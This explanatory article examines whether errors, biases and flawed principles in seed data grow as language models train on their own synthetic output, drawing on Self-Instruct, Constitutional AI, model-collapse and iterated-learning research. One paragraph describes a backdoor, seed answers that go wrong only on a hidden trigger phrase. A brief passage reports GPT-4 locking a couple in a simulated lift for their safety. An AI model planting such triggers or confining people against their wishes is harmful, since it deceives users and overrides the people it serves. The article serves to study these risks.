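# Do small flaws in seed data grow when AI models train on their own output?

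## Seed data, self-generated data and rounds of training

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text. For years, people wrote nearly all the text that these models learned from. Developers now also use synthetic data, which is training data written by a model. They often generate it from seed data, a small starting set of examples, instructions or principles (written rules that a model applies when it criticises, revises or ranks answers). A mistake or distortion in the seed data can therefore spread to a much larger body of text and to the model trained on it, whose own output may help train the next model. Researchers have begun to ask whether such flaws grow, persist or fade as this cycle repeats.

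A model can generate far more data than the seed set contains. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn 175 human-written tasks into about 52,000 instructions, or about 300 per seed task. The SYNTH corpus, described in *It's All Training* (2026), starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Its makers, at the company PleIAs and several universities, amplified each seed passage 100 times and ended with almost 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

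Suppose a company writes 200 seed instructions with answers, and one answer says to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius by subtracting 32 and multiplying by 9/5 instead of 5/9. That rule turns a healthy body temperature of 98.6 °F into about 120 °C rather than 37 °C. The company has a model write 20,000 new items in the style of the 200, trains a model on them, has that model write the next 20,000, and continues for ten rounds. The mistake might become more common, because new conversion exercises imitate the old one. It might stay at about one item in 200. It might fade, because the model's earlier training data included the correct formula many times. Or it might turn into a more general error, such as a tendency to invert fractions in all kinds of unit conversion, which a search for the original sentence would miss. The outcome depends on how the company trains its models and on what it carries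 over from one round to the next.

### How models learn from data

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of the connections inside it, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write this objective as maximising the sum of log P(token | preceding tokens) over the whole text. Pre-training takes weeks or months and billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It produces a base model with broad knowledge but little ability to follow instructions. When Wang and colleagues tested plain GPT-3 on instructions, it mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop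 where an answer should end.

Supervised fine-tuning applies the same kind of objective to a smaller set of requests paired with good answers. The objective is optimal when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. If 3% of answers about temperature use the wrong formula, a perfect learner will use it in 3% of its own answers. For the flaw to grow, something else has to raise that rate. There may be too few examples to estimate the frequency well, or the developer may sample in a way that favours the likeliest answers. Selection, which is any step that keeps some generated items and drops others, can also raise it.

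Preference training works with comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. A model can stand in for the people, and developers may give it written principles to judge by. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the scoring model and trains on the pairs themselves. Each item holds a request, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, give the loss for one item as −log σ(βΔ), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and

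Δ = log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)].

Here π is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen copy, the reference. The two are equal at the start, so Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, Δ rises to log 4, about 1.39, and with β set to 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626.

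This formula sets no frequency for the model to match. As long as the pairs consistently favour a trait, a wider gap keeps lowering the loss. The restraints are β, which sets how tightly the model is held to the reference, and the limited length of training. In theory, DPO therefore leaves more room than supervised fine-tuning for a trait to outgrow its frequency in the data. DPO also doesn't directly train against a flaw that both answers in a pair share, such as the same wrong conversion formula.

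The most obvious reason to let models write such data is cost. Banerjee and colleagues put a human preference comparison at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at between one and two cents. With three small open models, a few hundred dollars of synthetic comparisons achieved most of the gain possible from synthetic data. Human comparisons on general helpfulness became competitive only at $13,000, and for one of the three models they were not competitive even then. Another reason is that developers expect human text to run short. Synthetic data also gives them more control over what models learn. SYNTH's developers wanted to decide which facts their models memorise and in which languages, and they wanted worked reasoning, which is rare on web pages.

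The benefit of synthetic data in the experiments of Banerjee and colleagues soon levelled off, and they suspect this happened because one small model wrote every example and one judge labelled them all. Any consistent flaw in that model or judge would also affect the whole set. *It's All Training* similarly says that a lack of diversity in the model that writes SYNTH's questions would spread to the entire corpus.

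### What passes from one round to the next

A round is one cycle in which a model generates data and a model then trains on it. Papers also speak of cycles, generations or iterations. A lineage is a chain of models in which each learns from data that the one before it wrote. Developers can build a lineage in two ways, and Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, used both:

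```
RESTARTED TRAINING
original model + seed data  →  model 0  →  writes data 1
original model + data 1     →  model 1  →  writes data 2
original model + data 2     →  model 2  →  writes data 3

CONTINUED TRAINING
original model + seed data  →  model 0  →  writes data 1
model 0        + data 1     →  model 1  →  writes data 2
model 1        + data 2     →  model 2  →  writes data 3
```

In restarted training, every round trains a fresh copy of the original model, so only data passes between rounds. The wrong temperature formula can carry over only through the text, and each fresh copy starts with the original model's correct knowledge. In continued training, every round trains the previous round's model further, so both weights and data pass on, and correct knowledge that training has overwritten does not come back by itself. For DPO, Roe and colleagues used the model that starts each round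 as the reference. In their continued runs, the reference therefore changes every round, and the loss ties each model to its immediate predecessor but not to the original.

Developers also choose whether to discard the earlier data and train only on the newest batch, called replacement, or keep everything and add the new batch to the pool, called accumulation. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) summarises earlier work in which degradation stays bounded under accumulation and can grow without bound under replacement. That work assumes sound starting data, but accumulation also keeps any bad seed items. After ten rounds of 20,000 items, the company's 200 seed items would make up about a thousandth of the accumulated pool, and the wrong formula would still be among them.

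Replacing earlier data in each round is a harsher test than keeping it, and probably a less realistic one. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that many prominent experiments assume all earlier data is deleted, which no leading laboratory does when it pre-trains a model. Their argument is about pre-training on web text, though, and a small team that fine-tunes a model on its own output might well discard the previous batch.

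### Kinds of flaw and ways to measure them

An error is a wrong item, like the conversion rule. Someone who checks that item against a reference book can find it.

A bias is a skewed frequency, so a dataset can be biased even if every item in it is correct. SYNTH's makers anticipated one such bias. They wrote questions to fit passages that already contained the answers. Left alone, this method would have produced a corpus in which every question has a confident reply, and a model trained on it would have learned always to answer. To prevent this, they made 20% of the items call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Fact-checking the items one by one would not have revealed the problem, because it is visible only in how often each kind of reply appears.

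A planted trigger is an input pattern that sets off a behaviour an attacker has hidden in the model, and the hidden link between the two is a backdoor. In the company's case, the seed answers might use the wrong temperature conversion formula only when the request contains a particular odd phrase. The model would still answer ordinary test questions correctly. Van Duijn and colleagues note that synthetic corpora are usually too large for anyone to audit in full, so such answers can go unnoticed until the phrase appears in a real request.

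Claims that a flaw "grew" can refer to three quantities. The first is the share of the data that carries the flaw. For planted content, this is the infection rate, the share of a model's synthetic data that contains the planted material. The second is how strongly a trained model shows the flaw. For backdoors, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is how often a poisoned model shows the planted behaviour when tested. The third is the number of rounds the flaw lasts.

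A flaw's share of the training data can differ from how often the model makes that error on relevant questions. The wrong conversion rule makes up half a percent of the seed set, yet a model might apply it to every temperature question because no other seed item covers the subject. Later rounds might then contain fewer temperature questions, so the rule's share of the data would fall while the model's answers to those questions stayed just as wrong.

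Roe and colleagues vary how many examples go into the seed set and into each later round. A judge model (GPT-4o-mini) scores how strongly responses show a trait on a scale from 1 to 100, and the researchers track the score across rounds. They call a rising score amplification, a steady one maintenance and a falling one decay. A run counts as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score is at least 15 points higher than that of the model trained on the seed data. This margin keeps noise in the judge's scores from being counted as amplification. It also means that a trait scoring above 85 after the seed stage cannot count as amplified, however harmful it is.

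### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality and of rare content when models train repeatedly on model output. The idea became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and had it generate a data set of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that output and repeated the process for nine generations. When none of the original text was kept, performance worsened by 20 to 28 points of perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text. The loss was minor when every round included a random tenth of the original text. In one example, the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. The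 main cause is sampling. An item that makes up one part in 200 of a distribution has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 200, and a model that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. The limits of the model and of the training procedure add further errors. Rare content disappears first, and in the late stage the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original.

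Shumailov and colleagues assume that the first data set is clean and measure how far later models stray from it. But faithful copying also preserves any flaws in the seed data. If that data contained the wrong temperature formula, a series of models that reproduced it perfectly would show no collapse, and every model would repeat the wrong formula.

Model collapse can remove a rare flaw, such as one wrong item among 200, because models may well lose rare content through sampling. A widespread bias is more likely to grow, because common patterns become more frequent as rare ones disappear. Van Duijn and colleagues list this among the risks of synthetic data and expect it to compound with each round, but their claim is a warning in a textbook and still needs testing.

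A flaw also doesn't have to make the writing worse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) distinguishes collapse, which always worsens performance, from the transfer of a trait from a teacher model to a student, which may leave performance intact. It also distinguishes collapse from data poisoning, in which an attacker chooses the damage. Roe and colleagues therefore score every response for coherence as well as for the trait, to tell a model that has become more sycophantic from one that has only become incoherent.

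Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of "collapse" in 28 papers, including a rise in average error, a loss of variety and the disappearance of rare data. They show how these differ in the simplest mathematical case, which is to fit a bell curve to data, draw a new sample from the fitted curve, fit again and repeat. The曲 curve's width shrinks to zero. Its distance from the true curve also grows without limit, but because the centre drifts, not because the width shrinks. An average over everything a model does can likewise rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the flaw in question.

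Turgeman and Tirer prove that in a bell-curve model with accumulation, any fixed share of fresh real data in each round, however small, eventually brings the estimates back to the true distribution. In the proof, the true distribution is whatever distribution the real data follow. If the people who write the fresh data share the bias of those who wrote the seed set, the estimates will therefore converge on a distribution with that bias.

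## What the first round does to a flawed instruction or principle

How far a seed flaw spreads in the first round depends largely on which step of the process uses the flawed text. Self-Instruct, the method Wang and colleagues used to turn 175 tasks into about 52,000 instructions, is a good example for tracing a flaw because the paper includes the prompts.

### How Self-Instruct uses its seed tasks

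Each of the 175 tasks consists of an instruction and one worked example. To get new instructions, the pipeline draws eight at random from the pool, six written by humans and two written by the model at earlier steps, and lists them as tasks 1 to 8. GPT-3 continues the list, to task 15 at most. Given another prompt with 31 labelled examples, GPT-3 separates classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers, from all others. It then writes inputs and answers for each new instruction. An instruction joins the pool only if its wording is not too close to any already there. Wang and colleagues repeated these steps until they had the full set, with 82,439 worked examples, and then trained GPT-3 on it. This is a single round, since no model trains until the end, but thousands of prompts within it reuse earlier output.

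Suppose that one of the 175 human-written instructions contains the wrong conversion rule: "Convert this temperature to Celsius by subtracting 32 and multiplying by 9/5." Each prompt includes six of the 175, so the flawed instruction appears in 6/175, or 3.4%, of prompts, which is about 343 times in 10,000. An instruction that the model wrote appears far less often, because each prompt includes only two of these, drawn from a growing pool. If each prompt adds five instructions, 10,000 prompts produce 50,000. An instruction that joined when the pool held 100 model-written ones will then appear (2/5) × ln(50,000/100), or about 2.5, more times on average. A human author's mistake therefore appears over a hundred times as often as a mistake that the model makes early in the run.

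GPT-3 may not copy the flawed instruction when it sees it, however, because the prompt asks for new tasks and contains seven other examples. The flawed instruction starts as one of 175, or 0.57%. To keep that share among 50,000 new instructions, its flawed rule would have to appear in 286 of them, or 0.83 for each of the 343 prompts that contain it. At five new instructions per prompt, that is one in six of the instructions those prompts produce, the rate we would expect if GPT-3 ignored the two model-written examples and imitated the six human-written ones equally often. If only one in ten of those prompts leads to a flawed instruction, the number of flawed instructions grows from one to about 34, but their share falls to 0.07%.

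The similarity filter makes literal copying even harder. It uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and rejects any new instruction that scores 0.7 or more against one in the pool. "Converting 85 F to Celsius" and "Converting 70 F to Celsius" score 0.8, so the filter would reject the second. "How many degrees Celsius is an oven set to 350 F?" scores about 0.13 against the first and passes. A flaw can therefore spread more easily in new wording than in the original wording. No step checks whether answers are correct. The pipeline drops worked examples that give different answers to the same input, but this doesn't catch a model that applies the same wrong formula every time.

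In the company's case, the mistake was in an answer, and Self-Instruct handles answers differently. The prompts that generate instructions contain no answers, and the prompts that generate answers open with a fixed set of worked examples from the seed tasks. A wrong answer to any other seed task, which means most of them, would never appear in a generation prompt. One of the fixed examples correctly converts 85 °F to 29.44 °C. If its author had multiplied by 9/5 instead of 5/9, the wrong result, 95.4 °C, would have appeared in the prompt for every non-classification task, more than 40,000 times. Depending on where it occurs in the seed data, the same wrong formula can therefore appear in none of the relevant prompts, in 3.4% of them or in all of them.

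That fixed prompt contains an error. One task asks for all the country names in a passage, but the eight in the answer include "English", "British", "German" and "Chinese". Wang and colleagues don't report testing whether later lists of countries repeated the mistake.

A wrong answer can also come back as an example within the same round if a pipeline returns complete items to the pool. Self-Instruct returns only instructions. Similarly, *OpenCodeInstruct* (2025), a large set of programming exercises, generated 1.43 million coding instructions with solutions, then discarded the solutions and kept the instructions as seeds for further generation. This stops a wrong solution from serving as an example, but an ill-posed question can still serve as one.

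### Errors in the finished data

Self-Instruct's output had many errors that may not have come from the seeds. One author checked 200 random instructions, each with one worked example. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of items, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the answer was correct in 58%. Only 54% of items met all three criteria. With errors in the other 46%, the effect of a single bad seed would be very hard to notice.

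Training on this data still raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 (on ROUGE-L, scaled to 100). Wang and colleagues suggest that the model could learn even from wrong items because they often had the right format or were partly correct. But the errors did hurt the model's performance. When the researchers had InstructGPT, a better model, rewrite all the answers, GPT-3 trained on the new version did 10% better in human ratings.

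In *Under the Surface* (2024), Das, de Langis and colleagues audited 800 items, 200 from each of four synthetic instruction sets. They found error rates close to 50% in Self-Instruct and in a similar set called Unnatural Instructions. Errors were more common in closed questions, which have a definite answer, than in open ones such as creative tasks. In one Self-Instruct item, the instruction was to list countries that border each other, one per line, and the answer was "(a)". Other verdicts are more debatable. One answer said that people who went swimming could not have left their keys on top of a car. The auditors marked it wrong because the swimmers might have done so in a place with little theft.

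Das and colleagues also tested how errors in training data affect a model. They corrupted half of 10,000 training items, for example by swapping "True" and "False" or replacing numbers with random ones, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 on them. On one human-written set, Supernatural Instructions, the corrupted version produced a worse model than the clean one. A flawed seed would do a different kind of damage if it led to answers that all used the same wrong formula, because a model can learn that formula. Random wrong numbers contain no such rule, so this experiment may understate how readily a model learns a consistent error.

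GPT-3 wrote the Self-Instruct data in 2022, and the other three sets in the two audits are only slightly newer, so the audits' percentages are no guide to the error rate in data from current models.

### Seeds and questions in newer pipelines

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve both the questions and the answers by having a small model, Qwen3-4B, reason step by step before it wrote each new question and again as it solved it. The paper used 893 reasoning questions as seeds, two in each prompt. A given seed therefore appears in only about 22 of 10,000 prompts, but it probably has more influence each time because it is one of two examples instead of one of eight.

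A model trained on 5,000 ordinary Self-Instruct items averaged 42.7% on four mathematics and science tests. Adding reasoning to the answers raised the average to 49.5%, and adding it to the questions as well raised the average to 53.0%. An answer check, which kept only 2,926 of the 5,000 items, raised it to 57.2%. Nearly half of the total gain came from adding reasoning to the answers.

To run the check, Yu and colleagues had the model answer each question several times without the seed examples in the prompt, and kept the item only if the most common answer matched the one written with the question. The check should therefore remove an error that the model makes only because of a seed, but it keeps any error that the model makes consistently without one. The wrong temperature formula would probably fail the check, because most models give the right one when nothing in the prompt suggests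 otherwise.

Human-written data has flaws too. Yu and colleagues applied another filter, based on a scoring model, to real users' prompts, and the average score of the model trained on them rose from 46.8 to 50.7. With ordinary Self-Instruct data, the same filter raised the average only from 47.4 to 49.1. The researchers attributed the difference to noise in the human prompts.

Some developers do without seeds and simply have a model write questions and answers. This rules out seed flaws but introduces others. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *QAQ*, found coding questions about invented things such as a "gritty sulla matrix", and an item in which the whole question was "Hi!" and the reply was incoherent. To find bad items, they measure how much the answer helps a model to predict the question:

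log PPL(question) − log PPL(question | answer),

where PPL is perplexity. A low value suggests that the answer has little to do with the question, and a very high one that it merely repeats it. They rank the items by this measure with a strong and a weak model, and keep the quarter on which the strong model's rank exceeds the weak one's by most. A coding model trained on that quarter solved 77.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 78.1% for the full set and 73.8% for a random quarter.

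Such a measure tests whether a question and answer belong together, so it can miss wrong answers. For example, a question asking for a conversion to Celsius is just as easy to guess from a wrong conversion as from a right one.

Lei and colleagues also write that pipelines with seeds inherit the seeds' biases, but they don't test this. *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025) likewise ties the quality of its synthetic data to that of its seeds and leaves a fuller study of seed choice to future work. The idea that bad seeds make bad data is thus a common assumption, but none of these papers changes one seed and traces the effect.

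### Training from written principles

A principle enters the data differently, because the model applies it instead of imitating it. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind. The researchers, at Anthropic, wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, and they wrote 16 principles for each of the method's two stages.

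In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a request that invites a harmful reply. It is then prompted to criticise its answer in light of a principle and rewrite it. Bai and colleagues did this four times for each of 182,831 requests, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model writes two answers to each request, and another model judges which is better according to a randomly drawn principle. A preference model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning, is trained on these judgements and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

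Suppose one principle in each set is to prefer the answer that sounds more certain. Its author wanted less waffle, but the rule also favours a confident wrong conversion over a hedged right one. The model would use this principle in about 45,700 of the 731,000 revisions, and at least once for 23% of the requests. In the second stage, it would use the principle in about 11,400 comparisons, or 3.6% of the preference data.

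This is almost the same as the 3.4% of prompts that contain a given seed instruction in Self-Instruct, but a flawed principle has a larger effect each time it is used. The model may write something unrelated to a seed instruction, which is only one of eight examples, but it bases its whole judgement on the principle. The principle can also apply to medicine or law as easily as to temperatures. It influences more than the comparisons it was drawn for, because the preference model learns from all the verdicts together and then scores every answer during reinforcement learning.

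Several features of the method limit the influence of any one principle. A later revision under a sound principle can repair an earlier revision made under a flawed one. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles gave a more robust preference model than using the same one for every label. They also recorded the judge's verdicts as probabilities, not all-or-nothing choices. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its verdicts were overconfident, so they limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Without that limit, the trained models gave more extreme responses. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were still generally less harmful than the originals, so a flawed judgement doesn't always produce a flawed training item.

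The evidence on the principles is thin. Adding more principles did not significantly change the harmlessness scores of revised answers. Rewriting some to discourage accusatory or overreactive answers seemed to improve behaviour, but this was an impression from reading the output. A single round can also turn a preference into a mannerism. With too much training, the models became overly harsh or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most replies to hostile requests.

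Anthropic's *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested training with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". With only one principle, random drawing offers no protection against a flaw, because every verdict depends on how the judge interprets the same sentence.

### How much the wording and the judge matter

*C3AI* (2025) compared 185 principles by having Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, apply each one to 1,800 conversations for which people had already chosen the better of two responses. The model's choices matched the human ones 57.8% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Individual principles ranged from 51.1% to 62.5%. Positive wording ("choose the most reliable response") raised the odds of a match by 27% compared with negative wording, which would raise a principle's match rate from 55% to about 61%. These differences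 are modest and come from one small model.

The researchers then trained one model with 58 principles published by Anthropic and another with a subset of 15. Both resisted misuse better than the starting model, scoring 0.700 and 0.688 against its 0.493. Removing three quarters of the principles made little difference on this measure, though the smaller set did better against attempts to bypass the safety training (0.679 against 0.580). But the trained models didn't best follow the principles on which the judge agreed most with people. Agreement was highest for principles about ethics and rights, but when another copy of Llama-3-8B judged responses by one called "Ethical Sensitivity", it preferred the trained models' responses to the starting model's in less than a quarter of cases. Developers can't safely predict what a model will learn from a principle by reading it, or even by testing it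 as a rule for judging.

Working backwards is no easier, and someone who has only the preference data can't count on recovering the flawed principle behind it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), researchers had two models each infer a set of principles from the same human preference data. The two sets predicted new preferences almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%, but differed greatly in content. One stressed empathy and relationships, while the other stressed practical advice and managing the conversation.

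Even a principle that isn't wrong can be harmful if it is vague or conflicts with another. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harming humans through action or inaction. When told of a deadly epidemic and a lockdown outside, GPT-4 locked a couple in the lift for their own safety.

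Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such problems in model specifications (specs), the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other, and collected answers from 12 leading models of the time. In more than 70,000 cases, the answers diverged substantially across most of the models.

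Zhang and colleagues then had three AI judges check the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own spec. All five models broke the spec in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they disagreed least. The researchers conclude that disagreement points to faults in the spec. Some of their examples support this. When a user asks for risky information that might serve legitimate research, refusing breaks a rule to assume good intentions, and answering breaks a safety rule. But hard requests could produce both disagreement and rule-breaking even under a well-written spec, which may explain part of the pattern.

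The judges' disagreements matter more for training data. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers as problematic, and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. Agreement across all three judges was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement). In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science course without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge passed an answer that complied, because it contained nothing false, while Claude flagged it for the omission. If a developer used these models to label training data, the choice of judge would decide which reading of the rule the next model learned. The study tested only finished models, so it doesn't show how much of that difference would survive training.

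Clearer rules can reduce such disagreement. He et al. found that rewriting ambiguous rules and telling judges how to interpret them each made verdicts significantly more consistent on 5,000 real user scenarios. But judges can also apply a bad rule consistently. If every judge had read "prefer the answer that sounds more certain" the same way, the labels would favour overconfidence more uniformly.

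The survey *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) warns that AI feedback based on flawed principles will "consistently and efficiently instill those flaws" in the model. This is plausible, but the survey offers no experiment to support it. A search of preprints from 2025 onward found no study that tracked a deliberately planted flawed principle over several rounds, though one may exist elsewhere. Such a test would matter because a principle, unlike a seed instruction, doesn't have to survive in the data to affect later rounds. If developers give the judge the same written list in every round, the flaw re-enters training each time, even if the previous model learned little of it.

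## Mathematical models of a flaw passed from round to round

What happens to a flaw after the first round depends on how faithfully each model repeats it and on how much fresh data dilutes it. A simple recurrence combines the two. It is an illustration, not a result from the literature:

next flawed share = h·f + (1 − h)·g·b

Here b is the current share of flawed items, h is the share of fresh data in the next training set, and f is the flaw rate in that fresh data. The copying factor g is the flaw's rate in a model's output divided by its rate in the data the model learned from. A calibrated model's outputs show a bias at about the same rate as its training data, so its copying factor is about 1.

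If the fresh data is free of the flaw (f = 0), each round multiplies the flawed share by g(1 − h). The share grows if this product is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose models repeat the wrong temperature formula 20% more often than they saw it, so g = 1.2. With 30% fresh data, the product is 0.84, so the flawed share shrinks by 16% a round and would fall from 0.5% to below 0.1% within ten rounds. With 10% fresh data, the product is 1.08, so the share grows by 8% a round and would double from 0.5% in nine rounds. This growth must eventually level off, because g can't stay at 1.2 once nearly every item carries the flaw.

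If a share f of the fresh data also has the flaw, and g(1 − h) is below 1, the flawed share settles at hf / (1 − (1 − h)g). For example, if 30% of the data is fresh, 0.5% of the fresh data is flawed and g = 1.2, the flawed share settles at 0.94%, almost twice the rate in the fresh data. If g = 1, it settles at exactly f, however little fresh data there is. This matches Turgeman and Tirer's result for bell curves.

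The recurrence applies when each new batch replaces the old data. The flaw grows much more slowly when the company keeps the old data and adds to it. If the pool starts at the size of one batch, grows by a batch each round and receives no fresh data, a copying factor of 1.2 makes the flawed share of the pool 1.48 times as large after ten rounds, compared with 6.2 times if each batch replaced the last.

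The recurrence takes g as given. Published theories relate g to how a model chooses its outputs, what the model tended to produce before the round began, and which outputs people or filters keep.

### How calibration limits drift

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved a limit on how far a bias can drift when models label part of their successors' training data. Their main example is a program that tags photographs. Some users post pictures with the tags it suggests, others write their own, and the developer later collects both from the web to train an updated version. Each round adds m human-labeled examples and k examples labeled by the latest model to the training pool, and a new model learns from the whole pool.

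The proof relies on a property that they call consistent calibration. Let φ be a measure of bias, such as the share of female health workers tagged as nurses. A training method is consistently calibrated with error δ if

|E[φ(training data) − φ(model's labels)]| ≤ δ,

where E is the average over random samples and training runs. The condition must hold whatever labels the training data contains. If it does, then in every round the model's expected bias is within

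(m + k)/m · δ

of the bias in the original human data. If each round adds 1,000 human labels and 4,000 from the model, the multiplier is 5. A calibration error of two percentage points could then build up to ten points, but no further, even after thousands of rounds.

A short calculation gives the multiplier. Suppose the pool has drifted by D. A model trained on it can be off by at most D + δ, and its labels make up k/(m + k) of the new data. The rest are human labels, which haven't drifted. In the worst case, the pool therefore stops drifting when D = k/(m + k) × (D + δ), which gives D = kδ/m. The model then adds its own error δ, for a total of (m + k)/m · δ.

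In the terms of the recurrence, m/(m + k) is h, so the limit is δ/h. This is consistent with the example in which a flaw grew by 8% a round until it saturated. The definition covers every possible training set, including one in which five items in six carry the flaw. In that set, a copying factor of 1.2 produces an error of 17 points. With 10% fresh data, the theorem would then allow a drift of 167 points, which exceeds the maximum possible drift of 100 points.

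With no new human labels (m = 0), the simple formula gives no limit on the drift either, but a more detailed version in the paper does. If the starting pool is as large as each later batch, the drift can reach 3δ after ten rounds and 5.2δ after 100. It grows slowly because each new batch is a smaller share of the growing pool.

Taori and Hashimoto illustrate poor calibration with photographs of female health workers in which nurses outnumber doctors two to one and nothing visible distinguishes them. A model that always outputs the most likely label tags every new picture "nurse", while one that samples from its probabilities tags two thirds of them "nurse", which preserves the ratio. But the first model is right 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the sampler (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), so a developer who looks only at accuracy would choose the model that amplifies the bias. If each round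 added 1,000 human labels and 4,000 from that model, the share of "nurse" labels in the pool would move from 67% towards 93%.

Language models usually fall between these extremes, because developers often lower the temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely. For a single choice between two options, a temperature T raises both probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 0.7, a majority of 67% becomes 73%. If each new model learns the new proportions exactly, the majority reaches 98% after five rounds, while a wrong formula that appears in 10% of answers falls to 4% after one round and 1% after two. Favouring likely outputs therefore amplifies common flaws and suppresses rare ones. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, which include text generation, sampling was also the more stable method.

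The theorem limits drift away from the human data, whether or not that data was right. If human taggers label half of all female doctors as nurses, a perfectly calibrated model will do the same in every round. The proof also assumes that later human labels come from the same distribution as the first ones, so it doesn't cover a company that starts with a bad seed set and then adds better data.

Its assumption about inputs is more restrictive, because the kinds of photographs people take must stay the same from round to round. That is reasonable for a tagging program, but in Self-Instruct and its successors the model writes the questions as well as the answers. Taori and Hashimoto also simplify the proof by drawing a new pool in each round instead of extending the old one, though they expect this to matter little for large samples.

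The limit applies to an average over many possible lineages, and a single lineage can end up far from it. Suppose each round randomly samples 200 items, matching the previous round's frequencies on average, and one item starts out wrong. In the long run, the flaw disappears from 99.5% of lineages and takes over the other 0.5%, while the average share of wrong items stays at 0.5% throughout. With 20,000 items, 100 of them wrong at the start, reaching either outcome would take more than a thousand rounds on average, so chance matters mostly for small batches.

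### Learners that return to their prior

A language model also brings knowledge from its earlier training. Cognitive scientists have studied the effect of such knowledge in iterated learning, a model of how languages change as people pass them on. Each learner sees data from the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about the rule behind it, and produces data for the next. The learner's prior is what it tends to produce or believe before it sees the current round's data. The posterior is the probability of a hypothesis after the learner sees the data. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the hypothesis's prior probability times the probability of the data under that hypothesis.

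In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed learners that sample a hypothesis from the posterior. They proved that the probability of each hypothesis converges to its prior probability. Neither the starting data nor the amount of data per learner affects this final result, as long as it is possible to move between hypotheses.

Suppose there are only two hypotheses, a wrong conversion rule and the right one. A learner with the wrong rule produces a wrong item 90% of the time, and a learner with the right rule does so 10% of the time. The prior probability of the wrong rule is 0.2, and each learner sees one item. After a wrong item, the posterior for the wrong rule is

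0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69,

and after a right item it is 0.03. If the previous learner had the wrong rule, the next one therefore adopts it with probability 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, or about 0.63. The table gives the probability of the wrong rule in later rounds, and shows what happens if each learner sees ten items instead of one.

| Round | One item, wrong rule at the start | One item, right rule at the start | Ten items, wrong rule at the start |
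|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Limit | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The seed data enters the chain only in the first round, while the prior acts in every round. Once hypotheses occur at their prior rates, the data they generate has exactly the distribution implied by the prior. Averaging the posterior over this distribution gives the prior again: Σ P(hypothesis | data) × P(data) = P(hypothesis).

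A clean seed set gives no lasting protection in this model. When the chain starts with the right rule, the wrong one still reaches a probability of 0.19 by the fifth round, because learners were already inclined towards it. A flaw that contradicts a model's earlier knowledge should fade, as the wrong temperature formula probably would, but one that matches the model's habits can appear without any bad seed. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) lists habits that might serve as a language model's prior, including preferences for frequent forms and for simple ones. In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) used the convergence to measure GPT-4's prior, repeatedly building new prompts from its answers until the answers settled.

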